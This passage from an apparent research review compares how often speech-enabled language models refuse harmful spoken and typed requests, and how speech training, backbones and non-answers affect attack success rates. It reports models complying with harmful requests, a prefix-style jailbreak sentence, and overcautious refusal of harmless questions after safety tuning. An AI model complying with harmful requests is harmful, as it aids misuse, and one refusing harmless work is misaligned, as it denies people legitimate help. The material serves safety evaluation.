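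Speech itself made little difference to SALMONN. Switching from prompted typed questions to spoken ones raised the rate of harmful answers, counted by question, by 3.43 points for the smaller model and 5.04 for the larger, compared with about 30 for the Qwen models. SALMONN's rates were already 64% and 70% with typed questions, which left less room for an increase.

### How non-answers distort the comparison

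Llama Guard 3 only sorts replies into harmful and not harmful. The second group contains refusals, but also non-answers and harmless answers that stay on the subject. Let $a$ be the share of harmful answers, $r$ the share of refusals, $h$ the share of harmless but relevant answers and $u$ the share of non-answers, so that $a + r + h + u = 1$. With $P$ for the parent and $S$ for the speech model, both tested on text, the adaptation loss is

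$$r_P - r_S = (a_S - a_P) + (h_S - h_P) + (u_S - u_P)$$

Published attack success rates give only the first bracket. If speech adaptation makes a model give more non-answers, the last bracket is positive, and the loss of refusals is larger than one would estimate from the attack success rate alone.

SALMONN-7B may have a loss hidden in this way. On plain questions, 76% of its replies were harmless, compared with 60% of Vicuna-7B's. If half of Vicuna's harmless replies were refusals, it refused 30% of the time. SALMONN would then have refused less often than Vicuna unless at least 39% of its harmless replies were refusals.

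That seems unlikely, judging by how its replies to spoken questions begin. Yang and colleagues listed the most common opening words of harmful and harmless replies. Qwen2-Audio's harmless replies typically began with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so they were mostly real refusals. SALMONN-7B's harmless replies began with "To" or "Sure", just like its harmful ones. The team concluded that SALMONN-7B tries to answer everything and often fails to produce anything relevant.

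Qwen-Audio-Chat showed the same pattern. Only about 3% of its harmless replies to spoken questions began with "I'm", while most began with "The", as in "The question" or "The audio". Some of those could still be refusals, since a reply might begin by saying that the question is inappropriate. Attacks succeeded on 57% of attempts, and if most of the replies beginning with "The" are non-answers, the model refused almost none of the other 43%.

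Non-answers can also make a model that never refused look safer than it is. If such a model misunderstands much of its spoken input and its developers improve only its speech comprehension, its attack success rate will rise and it will appear to have become less safe. This may partly explain the difference between the two SALMONN models.

Harmless but relevant answers cause a milder version of the problem. All four speech models had their lowest rates by question on spoken questions about adult content, between 27% and 35%, compared with 81% to 98% on malware. Many of the adult-content questions probably have ordinary answers that the judge considered harmless, since four differently trained models are unlikely to have all learned to be especially careful about that topic.

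### Scoring only what the model understood

One remedy is to also ask the judge whether the reply does what the user asked. A reply that neither does so nor refuses is a non-answer, which the researcher can report separately instead of counting as safe. The same check works on harmless requests, and the 350 harmless counterparts that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the study could be used for this. If a speech model gives useful answers to only 60% of ordinary spoken questions and harmful answers to 55% of harmful ones, it is complying with nearly everything it can handle.

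Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, built the correction into the score. A judge model first decides whether a reply shows that the speech model understood the request. Replies that are irrelevant, nonsensical or merely repeat the question fail. Only the rest count towards the results, so the rates become

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{a}{1-u}, \qquad \text{refusal} = \frac{r}{1-u}$$

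An invented example shows what this changes:

| Replies to 100 spoken requests (invented) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 30 | 60 |
| Refusals | 20 | 40 |
| Non-answers | 50 | 0 |
| Attack success rate, all replies | 30% | 60% |
| Attack success rate, understood requests only | 60% | 60% |

Model A appears twice as safe as the other model on the usual score because it understands fewer of the harmful requests. On the corrected score, which counts only the requests that a model has understood, the two comply equally often.

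Aloufi and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2-Audio and to Phi-4-multimodal, a speech and vision model from Microsoft. They used 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, and had a speech synthesiser read them all in the same neutral voice. The judge labelled the response to each understood request as a refusal, harmless, risky but with a warning, or plainly harmful. The last two counted as successful attacks, since a warning doesn't make usable instructions safe.

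| Spoken requests the model understood | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 46.21% | 49.97% |
| Harmless response | 41.88% | 39.58% |
| Successful attack | 11.44% | 9.91% |

Almost 90% of Qwen2-Audio's replies were safe, but barely half of those were refusals. The others gave general information, discouraged the user or changed the subject. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% would give nearly twice the true refusal rate here, even with all the non-answers already removed.

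The correction was small for Qwen2-Audio. The percentages for each category imply that the judge accepted about 1,270 of the model's 1,400 replies as showing comprehension, so without the filter the attack success rate would have been about 10.4% instead of 11.4%. This matches the earlier finding that Qwen2-Audio's harmless replies are mostly explicit refusals and not confusion. The correction could be large for SALMONN and Qwen-Audio-Chat, whose harmless replies look much more like non-answers.

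The filter can also distort comparisons between a speech model and its parent. Under the judge's instructions, a refusal counts as evidence of understanding, but a model can write "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" in response to a recording it did not understand. The filter keeps such refusals while removing other confused replies. A parent that reads typed text will also understand nearly all the requests, while the speech model may understand only the simpler ones, so their corrected rates would cover different requests. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models understood and report the uncorrected rates alongside.

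The safety labels are less reliable than the comprehension filter. Aloufi and colleagues compared the judge with one human annotator, a co-author who did not see the judge's decisions. On the 50 replies from the safety test, the two agreed on comprehension 96% of the time but on the four-way safety label only 68% of the time. Some disagreements may have been between neighbouring labels, such as a refusal and a harmless response. Those would not affect the attack success rate but would affect a refusal rate, which is needed to calculate the adaptation loss.

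The study also found that Qwen2-Audio's safety was about 31% worse with spoken requests than with typed ones, compared with 22% for Phi-4-multimodal. These are relative changes, so the 31% isn't comparable to the 30.72 points calculated above. But they support the conclusion that speech weakens Qwen2-Audio's safety even after excluding misunderstood requests.

### Testing Qwen-7B itself

Neither this study nor *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* supplies the missing value of $x$, because both started with models that had already been adapted for speech. Aloufi and colleagues compared how finished speech models responded to typed and spoken input. The second paper trained finished speech models further. Those models were the correct baseline for its own question, and because the audio encoders stayed frozen, it could attribute any change in safety to the language model.

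Measuring $x$ would take little effort, since Qwen-7B's weights are public and the test needs only typed questions. Scoring the replies is harder. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 0.73 for the base checkpoint Falcon3-7B-Base, but much of that output was degenerate continuation (text that runs on without really answering) rather than compliance with the request.

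With SALMONN, non-answers made a model look safer than it was, whereas here they made a base checkpoint look more dangerous. If the same happened with Qwen-7B, $x$ would be too high, and we would wrongly credit speech adaptation with removing harmful answers that were never usable. Testing this would require counting Qwen-7B's harmful answers, refusals, harmless answers and non-answers separately, and rescoring Qwen-Audio-Chat's replies in the same way.

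It would also need a suitable chat template. Chu and colleagues wrote their instruction data in ChatML, which puts markers around each turn of a conversation, so that is the obvious format to try first. Trying a plain format with only "User" and "Assistant" labels would show how much the result depends on the markers.

A second test could give the harmful spoken questions to Qwen-Audio, the checkpoint from before instruction tuning, whose language model still has Qwen-7B's own weights. Qwen-Audio might well transcribe many of the questions instead of answering them, since transcription was a large part of the encoder's training. But any refusals would have to come from Qwen-7B, and comparing them with Qwen-Audio-Chat's would show whether the 20,000 instruction examples removed or added refusals of spoken requests.

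## Whether the backbone predicts refusals across released speech models

If the text backbone explains weak refusals, speech models built on safety-trained text models should refuse more than those built on base checkpoints. Among released models, this is roughly true for typed requests but not for spoken ones. One of the models that most reliably refuse spoken requests was apparently built on a base checkpoint, and one that hardly ever refuses them was built on a safety-trained Llama.

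Both are in VoiceBench. Chen and colleagues gave each assistant 520 AdvBench requests, first in writing and then in a synthetic voice, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The pipeline in the first row consists of a speech recogniser and an unmodified Llama.

| System | Text model | Refusal rate, typed | Refusal rate, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.54% | 98.08% |
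| DiVA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.23% | 98.27% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.46% | 11.35% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | 96.73% | 96.73% |
| VITA | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 95.19% | 26.73% |
| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2-0.5B | 92.88% | 57.50% |
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2-0.5B | 86.35% | 37.12% |
| Moshi | Helium | – | 44.23% |

Refusal rates on typed requests are all high because plain AdvBench is too easy, so they are weak evidence about the text models. Refusal rates on spoken requests vary widely, but not by type of parent text model. The two speech models with safety-trained parents refused 98% and 11% of spoken requests, and the others fell in between.

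Some of the low refusal rates probably reflect confusion, since a search for refusal phrases counts a garbled reply as a failure to refuse. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the assistants' answers to ordinary spoken questions from 1 to 5. Mini-Omni averaged 1.95, Moshi 2.01 and Mini-Omni2 2.32, so many of their replies to harmful requests were probably also useless.

This explanation doesn't fit LLaMA-Omni. It scored 3.70 on ordinary spoken questions, about the same as DiVA (3.67) and Qwen2-Audio (3.74), yet it refused only 59 of the 520 harmful requests while they refused more than 500. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that it complies with harmful requests. GPT-4o judged its replies to 246 requests from four public test sets, and LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of them when spoken and 9.6% when typed.

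### What LLaMA-Omni lost

LLaMA-Omni is the rare case where published figures allow the full split into backbone deficit, adaptation loss and speech-input effect. When the pipeline gets typed requests, no speech recognition is involved, so its 96.54% is the refusal rate of LLaMA-Omni's own parent. With GPT-4o as the reference model (98.27% on typed requests), the split is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{backbone deficit} &= 98.27 - 96.54 = 1.73 \\
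\text{adaptation loss} &= 96.54 - 98.46 = -1.92 \\
\text{speech-input effect} &= 98.46 - 11.35 = 87.11
\end{aligned}
$$

for a total gap of 86.92 points. The backbone explains almost none of it. But neither does any loss of Llama's written refusals, since LLaMA-Omni refused ten more typed requests than its parent did.

Speech adaptation did make the model worse at following typed formatting instructions. It followed 45% of the prompts in one test, compared with 74% for its parent. It still refused blunt typed requests, although a harder test might show some damage to its refusals.

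LLaMA-Omni fits neither of the two usual explanations well. It keeps Llama's refusals of typed requests but lacks refusals of spoken ones, which Llama never had because it took no audio. LLaMA-Omni's training on short, cooperative replies to spoken instructions may have taught it to answer whatever it hears.

Adding audio to a typed request does not by itself stop LLaMA-Omni from refusing. The model needs some audio input, so Peng and colleagues attached one second of silence to each typed request, and it still gave few harmful answers. In their plots of the model's final-layer vectors, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single cluster when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they formed separate groups whether typed or spoken.

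### Speech models that share a backbone

A more direct test of the backbone explanation is to compare speech models that started from the same text model. Foo and Lee measured how often several speech models refused harmful spoken requests before they changed anything inside the models:

| Text model | Speech model | Refusal rate, spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ultravox | 83% |
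| Llama 3.1 8B | LLaMA-Omni | almost none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% |

Audio Flamingo 3's 68% corresponds to 41 refusals, so these rates seem to come from only about 60 recordings per model. The difference between DeSTA2.5-Audio and Ultravox is about two recordings, which is too small to be meaningful. The other differences are far too large to be due to chance.

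Building on a safety-trained text model does not guarantee that a system will refuse spoken requests, as the Llama group shows. If the VoiceBench pipeline is included, systems based on the same Llama refuse between almost none and 98% of these requests. The cause of this variation must come after the text model's own training.

The comparison can't show which part of the speech training is responsible, because these models differ in several ways. DeSTA2.5-Audio keeps its language model frozen and gives it a written transcript alongside the connector's output. It therefore works partly like a pipeline, and Llama can refuse based on the transcript. LLaMA-Omni uses no transcript, and its language model was also trained during speech training. Either difference could explain the result, as could the training data.

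The Qwen pair is weaker evidence. Foo and Lee list Qwen2.5-7B as the backbone of both models but don't specify whether each used the base or the chat version. If Audio Flamingo 3 started from one and Qwen2.5-Omni from the other, the 32-point difference could still be due to the backbone. This matters less for the Llama group, because the model that refuses least is the one that certainly started from the chat version.

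Other models with a common parent do behave alike. Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 both started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and Freeze-Omni's developers froze the language model. Peng and colleagues found that Freeze-Omni gave harmful answers to 13.0% of 246 spoken requests and VITA-1.5 to 14.6%, a difference of four requests.

### Typed and spoken requests across ten models

Peng and colleagues tested ten open speech models, enough for a rough comparison by type of parent model. Their benchmark mainly covers jailbreaks, but the table below gives only the results for plain harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

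| Speech model | Parent | Safety-trained parent | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yes | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Yes | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| VITA-1.5 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Yes | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | No | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| VITA-1.0 | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | No | 12.6% | 41.5% |
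| GLM-4-Voice | GLM-4-9B-Base | No | 18.7% | 19.5% |
| SpeechGPT | LLaMA-13B | No | 29.8% | 20.7% |
| SALMONN | Vicuna-13B | No | 38.2% | 38.6% |
| Spirit LM | Llama-2-7B | No | 56.1% | 27.2% |

The backbone predicts refusals of typed requests fairly well. The four models with safety-trained parents gave harmful answers to 9% of requests on average, compared with 27% for the other six. But two of those six, Qwen2-Audio and VITA-1.0, did as well as the models with safety-trained parents.

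On spoken requests, the averages are 24% and 26%, so the advantage nearly disappears. LLaMA-Omni accounts for most of this change, and without it the first average would be 12%. The second average is also probably too low. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to speech than to text, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor performance with audio. If these two models had understood more of the spoken requests, the gap between the groups would presumably be wider.

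These averages cover too few models to be conclusive, but they suggest that the parent text model strongly influences how a speech model handles typed requests, while the speech training determines whether that behaviour carries over to spoken requests.

Between VITA 1.0 and 1.5, the developers replaced the Mixtral backbone with the safety-trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The rate for spoken requests fell from 41.5% to 14.6%, but the rate for typed requests stayed at 12.6%, so the improvement may have come from better speech training rather than the new backbone.

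Peng and colleagues instead argue from their results that models which convert speech to discrete tokens, and train on mixtures of those tokens and text, preserve safety better than models that use continuous vectors. They cite GLM-4-Voice, which has nearly equal rates for text and speech. However, another of their tables lists its spoken rate as 26.4% rather than 19.5%, which would make the difference almost 8 points. DiVA and Qwen2-Audio, which use continuous vectors, have smaller differences than that and much lower rates.

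They also write that speech models typically extend a "pre-aligned" text model and so inherit part of its safety. By their own list of backbones, six of the ten open models don't have such a parent. (For SpeechGPT they name LLaMA-13B in one place and Vicuna-7B in another, but neither had safety training.)

The results don't seem to depend on synthetic voices. When six people recorded a subset of the requests, the attack success rate averaged 21.5% across all the models, including two commercial ones, against 22.1% for the standard synthetic voice in the same comparison. LLaMA-Omni's rate was 57.5%.

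### How a model from a base checkpoint learns to refuse

If Qwen2-Audio did start from Qwen-7B, it could have inherited all its refusals only if that base checkpoint refused about 97% of AdvBench requests. Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. If Qwen-7B's rate were similar, which is only a guess, Qwen2-Audio's adaptation loss would be about −76 points, meaning that most of its refusals came from speech adaptation.

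This could happen in three ways. First, a speech model can copy another chatbot's refusals from ordinary chat data, as Vicuna did. Mini-Omni, which refused 86% of typed requests, may be an example, since it was trained on many questions from Anthropic's preference data.

The second is preference training, which Qwen2-Audio went through, although its developers don't say whether the examples included harmful requests.

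The third is adding safety examples on purpose. In Kim and Kim's experiment, a few hundred examples made base checkpoints refuse most AdvBench prompts, but they worked less well on harder tests.

Qwen2-Audio shows a similar pattern. It refuses nearly all of the spoken AdvBench requests, but when Yang, Qu and colleagues gave it spoken FigStep questions with a typed request for detailed steps, 28% of its replies were harmful. One possible explanation is that its developers taught it to refuse with a small or narrow set of examples. But models with much more safety training also do worse on harder tests, so the pattern is only weak evidence for this explanation.

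Any of the three could work with typed examples alone if the connector's vectors affect the language model much as written words do. Qwen2-Audio refused 503 of the 520 requests in both typed and spoken form, so its refusals apply to speech, whether or not its developers trained it on spoken examples.

Developers rarely publish enough to distinguish these possibilities. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the model cards and technical reports of 38 instruction-following speech models. Developers documented a safety evaluation for only 11 of them. For three more, they discussed safety but didn't specify which languages they tested. Even a documented evaluation only describes how the finished model behaves, so it doesn't show which refusals the developers put into the training data.

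The backbone explanation is hard to check from the outside because a speech model that inherited its refusals may score the same as one that learned them from a few hundred added examples. Qwen2-Audio could have inherited its refusals if Held and colleagues are right that it started from Qwen2 Instruct, though its developers name Qwen-7B as the starting model.

### Whether Qwen2-Audio refuses everything

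A 97% refusal rate is less impressive if the model also refuses harmless requests. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested for such refusals in *AOR-Bench*, using speech that sounds harmful by itself but is harmless in context, for instance because the background noise comes from a game or a kitchen. They made 500 recordings from 50 scenes with ten spoken lines each, then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to get 3,000. People who checked a sample judged 92% of the lines harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

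Qwen2-Audio refused 17.8% of the harmless recordings, the lowest rate of the 12 models in the test. It also got the highest combined score, 82.8. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful recordings that a model refuses, $T$, and the share of harmless ones that it does not refuse, $1 - O$:

$$M = \frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}$$

Solving for $T$ gives the refusal rate for the harmful recordings, which are the same spoken lines without the background. For Qwen2-Audio, this rate is about 83%. The table compares Qwen2-Audio with four other models, and the values in the middle column come from the same calculation.

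| Model | Harmful speech refused (calculated) | Harmless recordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 17.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30.0% |
| MiMo-Audio | 41% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 48.8% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 42.8% |

So Qwen2-Audio does not refuse everything, and it separates the two kinds of recording better than the others. GPT-Audio refused both about equally often.

Qwen2-Audio may still not have understood the scenes. The harmless recordings differ from the harmful ones only in their background sound, so a model could also do well by refusing less whenever there is noise. Noise weakens refusals in some speech models, including the older Qwen-Audio-Chat. When Yang, Chun and colleagues added a written description of the background, over-refusal fell on average in every model, which suggests that the models had not made full use of the sound.

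This doesn't affect the main point that Qwen2-Audio answers most requests that merely sound harmful. It also answers ordinary spoken questions in VoiceBench well, which suggests that it doesn't refuse indiscriminately. Foo and Lee also checked for indiscriminate refusal. To pass their baseline check, a model had to refuse at least 70% of harmful requests and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio passed.

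### The argument that adding audio does no harm

In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested seven speech models with 1,495 jailbreak prompts converted to speech and concluded that adding audio "does not compromise the safety alignment" of the underlying language models. This is nearly the opposite of what most of this literature concludes. If they are right, the backbone should explain nearly everything about a speech model's refusals.

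Their results include a text baseline for four of the models. They measured the share of replies without a refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judged to violate a usage policy. A lower share is safer on both measures.

| Model | No refusal phrase: text baseline | No refusal phrase: speech | Policy violation: text baseline | Policy violation: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% | 55.2% | 71.6% | 66.4% |
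| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% | 85.2% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 54.8% | 80.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 19.0% | 49.6% | 35.0% |

Three of the four speech models did better than their text baselines on both measures. VoiceBench and JALMBench also show that Qwen2-Audio and DiVA behave almost identically with typed and spoken requests. So Song and colleagues are right that adding audio doesn't have to weaken refusals.

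They list LLaMA-Omni among the consistent models, but in the table its speech version was 17.5 points worse than the text baseline when measured by refusal phrases and 8.9 points worse when measured by policy violations. They also list DiVA, which has no text baseline in the table.

The choice of prompts also makes a loss hard to detect. Song and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had already got past ChatGPT's safeguards, so most of the text baselines were already weak. A text model that fails to refuse 68% of the prompts can get worse by at most 32 percentage points. Speech may also have made some prompts less effective for reasons unrelated to safety. The automatically generated prompts contain jumbled text, which the synthesiser spelled out letter by letter, and a model that can't follow such a recording is unlikely to give a harmful answer.

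The results table also doesn't name the checkpoints used as text baselines, calling them only the "base text-only models". The baseline for Qwen2-Audio could be Qwen-7B or one of several chat models, so it may not be the model Qwen2-Audio was built on.

### SALMONN and SpeechGPT under jailbreaks

Song and colleagues describe SALMONN as extremely strict because only 13.7% of its replies lacked a refusal phrase. Such strictness would be surprising in a model that started from Vicuna and apparently had no later safety training. It also conflicts with the results from their judge, which found policy violations in 57.7% of SALMONN's replies.

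Both figures can be correct only if many replies contain a refusal phrase and still violate the policy. At most 13.7% of all replies can be violations without such a phrase, so at least 44% must be violations with one. SALMONN might apologise and then answer, or repeat a phrase from the prompt. In either case, the 13.7% figure isn't evidence that SALMONN is strict. A second table in the same paper gives 35.6% for the same prompts, in which case at least 22% of all replies would still be violations that contain a refusal phrase.

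SALMONN's replies also had the lowest relevance score of the seven models, 1.53 out of 5. Song and colleagues interpret its failure to help with harmless requests as a consequence of strict safety. A simpler explanation is that it often didn't understand what it heard, as Yang, Qu and colleagues had already suggested for the smaller SALMONN. In JALMBench, SALMONN gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the plain requests when they were spoken and almost exactly the same share when they were typed.

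SpeechGPT had the weakest refusals, with no refusal phrase in 94.5% of replies and policy violations in 84.9%. The backbone explanation would predict this for a model that started from the original LLaMA, but there is no text baseline for SpeechGPT, so the result can't rule out damage from speech training. The ranking also depends on the test, since at least four other models gave more harmful answers than SpeechGPT on JALMBench's plain spoken requests.

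### Newer models and real voices

Savoldi and colleagues tested eight speech models, including recent commercial ones, on a new benchmark called RedVox. Volunteers recorded harmful statements in five languages and paired each with a short typed request. For example, a volunteer might say they want to open an illegal gambling parlour and type a request for advice. Other items were about stereotypes, or gave the whole request as text alongside silence or background noise. GPT-5.5 sorted the replies.

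| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% |

A reply is "safe by accident" when the model misunderstood the request and said something harmless. Such replies are now rare in most models, so they distort the comparison less than they did with SALMONN. GPT-realtime-2 is an exception, with almost one reply in ten safe by accident.

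Savoldi and colleagues also asked the same questions as text only. In their statistical model, adding silence to a typed request multiplied the odds of an unsafe or controversial reply by about 1.7, and speaking the harmful part multiplied them by about 2.6. The choice of speech model had a much larger effect, with the odds for Voxtral about 30 times those for GPT-realtime-2. The effect of speech was especially large for Voxtral and Phi-4-multimodal.

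Safety training by the speech developer doesn't guarantee safe replies either. Microsoft trained Phi-4-multimodal for safety, tested it with spoken input in eight languages, and documented the evaluation more thoroughly than most developers do. Yet up to 44% of its replies in RedVox were unsafe or controversial, depending on the type of input.

Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate was 5% in English and between 12% and 19% in the other four languages. This gap doesn't show where its refusals came from. It would be expected if the model learned to refuse mainly from English examples during speech adaptation, but text models also tend to have weaker safety training in other languages, and nearly every model in the test did worse outside English.

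In RedVox, the 24-billion-parameter version of Voxtral had the highest unsafe rate of the eight models. In Foo and Lee's analysis, a 3-billion-parameter version had the lowest refusal rate of five models, at 60%. Since both versions come from Mistral, the cause could be Mistral's text models or its speech training. Giving the same harmful requests in writing to the text model behind each version would help show which.

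## Experiments that change only the backbone or only the later training

Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni differ in text model, encoder, training data and amount of training, and any of these could explain why one refuses spoken requests and the other doesn't. Released models that share some parts aren't much easier to compare. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), which tests how well speech models cope with hesitant speech, includes two versions of VocalNet with the same encoder and training pipeline but different text models. The version with the larger text model did worse. The smaller version has the same text model and encoder as Qwen2.5-Omni, but scored 0.84 against Qwen2.5-Omni's 0.94. So the text model and the later training both affect how well a model copes with hesitant speech, but comparing released models can't show how much each contributes to refusals.

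Two kinds of experiment can separate the effect of the backbone from that of later training. Researchers can apply the same training recipe to several text models, so that only the backbone varies. Or they can test one model that already refuses, train it further and test it again, so that only the training varies.

### One image recipe on two text models

The closest precedent for swapping the backbone comes from models that take images. The public recipe for LLaVA v1.5, an open vision-language model, first trains a connector between an image encoder and a text model, then trains the connector and the text model together on instructions about images. Lee and colleagues used this recipe to build a model on Llama-2-Chat and, in an appendix, repeated it with Vicuna v1.5 7B. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify the replies to typed harmful requests, and separately counted how often each model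 refused harmless questions from XSTest.

| Text model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless questions refused before | Harmless questions refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 10.4% | 54.4% | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 11.6% | 58.7% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

Vicuna's attack success rate rose by 47 points, slightly more than Llama's. A text model without deliberate safety training can therefore still lose refusals, and those Vicuna learned from ChatGPT seem to have been about as fragile as the ones Meta trained into Llama.

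The experiment provides less evidence about how much a safer parent helps, because the two parents started only 1.2 points apart on this test. After training, the gap was 4.3 points, but even that may not be meaningful, since another table in the same paper gives 58.6% instead of 54.4% for what should be the same Llama-based model.

The Vicuna-based model also has exactly the same scores as the public LLaVA v1.5 7B, which Lee and colleagues list separately, so it may be the released model. If so, the Vicuna and Llama versions differed in training data as well as backbone, because Lee and colleagues removed unsafe examples before training the Llama version.

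Safety training after the image training mattered far more than the backbone. Lee and colleagues trained both finished models on VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 image instructions that includes harmful ones with safe replies. Attack success on typed requests fell to 0.7% for the Llama version and 1.0% for the Vicuna version, but both became overcautious, refusing 73% and 93% of the harmless questions. Mixing VLGuard into the image training instead lowered attack success only to 45% and 51%.

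### Loss and deficit on different tests

Zong and colleagues, who created VLGuard, compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the text model it was built on, using typed requests and no image. They also searched LLaVA's training data with Llama Guard and found 247 unsafe examples, including jailbreak prompts and explicit material. They then retrained the model without them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse. "Added sentence" again means the "Absolutely, here's" instruction.

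| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, added sentence | XSTest, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA 7B | 6.45% | 78.27% | 26.5% |
| LLaVA 7B, cleaned data | 5.77% | 73.27% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 10.62% | 82.31% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96% | 75.96% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.38% | 49.81% | 5.5% |
| LLaVA 13B | 2.12% | 74.23% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA 13B, cleaned data | 1.73% | 63.46% | 6.5% |

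Every version of LLaVA refused less than its parent on every test. Cleaning the data restored only some of the refusals, so harmless image instructions must have caused part of the loss, unless Llama Guard missed a lot of harmful ones. LoRA reduced refusals more than full training did on the original data, and about as much on the cleaned data. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples.

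Pantazopoulos and colleagues labelled replies by hand and also found that refusals were weaker. On plain questions, their LLaVA 13B gave harmful answers 6 percentage points more often than Vicuna 13B. When a jailbreak prompt came first, the difference was 27.5 points.

Zong and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same way, so their results can be split into backbone deficit and adaptation loss. For the fully trained LLaVA 7B with the original data, the split in percentage points is:

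| | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, added sentence | XSTest, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone deficit | 3.28 | 61.92 | 6.5 |
| Adaptation loss | 3.17 | 8.85 | 17.0 |

The Vicuna backbone accounts for seven eighths of the gap on the added-sentence test but little more than a quarter on XSTest, although the models are the same. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would blame either Vicuna or the image training, depending on the test. The loss on the added-sentence test also looks small because Vicuna refused only 31% of those requests to begin with. LLaVA lost 29% of those refusals, a larger share than the 19% it lost on XSTest.

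Neither study used a base checkpoint. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) did, using the same recipe to train image models from base Llama 2 and from Vicuna v1.5. The two did about equally well on ordinary image tasks. The training data included 40,000 written ShareGPT conversations, including some in which ChatGPT declines an offensive request. Models trained without these conversations had weaker safeguards, especially those built on base checkpoints. The evidence is sample replies to racist prompts, not refusal rates, but it suggests that image training that includes such conversations can teach a base model to refuse.

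Someone could measure this properly without training anything new. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) used the same training code to build 18 more image models from six text models and three image encoders. One of the six text models is Llama 2 Chat, so there are now public image models built on both the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

### From images to speech

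Speech models whose developers train the backbone will probably also lose refusals on typed requests. LLaVA lost refusals even when the prompt had no image, so the cause was probably the training on cooperative answers, and many speech recipes include similar training. The loss needn't happen when developers freeze the backbone, as DiVA's did.

The effect of the new input may differ more between speech and images. A spoken request contains the same words as a typed one, so a good connector can pass it to the backbone in a form that triggers the existing refusals. A harmful image often has no written equivalent in the backbone's safety training. Lee and colleagues found attack success rates of about 96% on tests with images, far above the rates for most speech models.

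A high AdvBench score is not enough to conclude that a speech recipe leaves typed refusals intact. LLaVA 7B still refused 94% of plain AdvBench requests, but its refusals dropped much more on XSTest. So although LLaMA-Omni refused typed AdvBench requests slightly more often than its parent, this doesn't necessarily contradict the image results.

### Speech training that adds refusals

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) started from Google's Flan-T5-XL and the chat version of Mistral-7B, two text models that seldom gave safe answers. They note that neither developer had explicitly trained its model to be safe. They trained both models on the same spoken data, 160,000 questions and answers that mixed general instructions with safety examples. They also made a third backbone by fine-tuning Mistral on a written version of this data before the speech training.

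Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud, producing 360 recordings. Claude 2.1 judged whether each reply was safe, and separately judged whether answers to 100 ordinary spoken questions were helpful. The results below are for models that first learned to transcribe speech.

| Backbone | Safe replies, text model, typed | Safe replies, speech model, spoken | Helpful answers, speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
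| Flan-T5-XL | 2.2% | 97.5% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 81.4% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, safety-tuned first | 63.9% | 84.2% | 81% |

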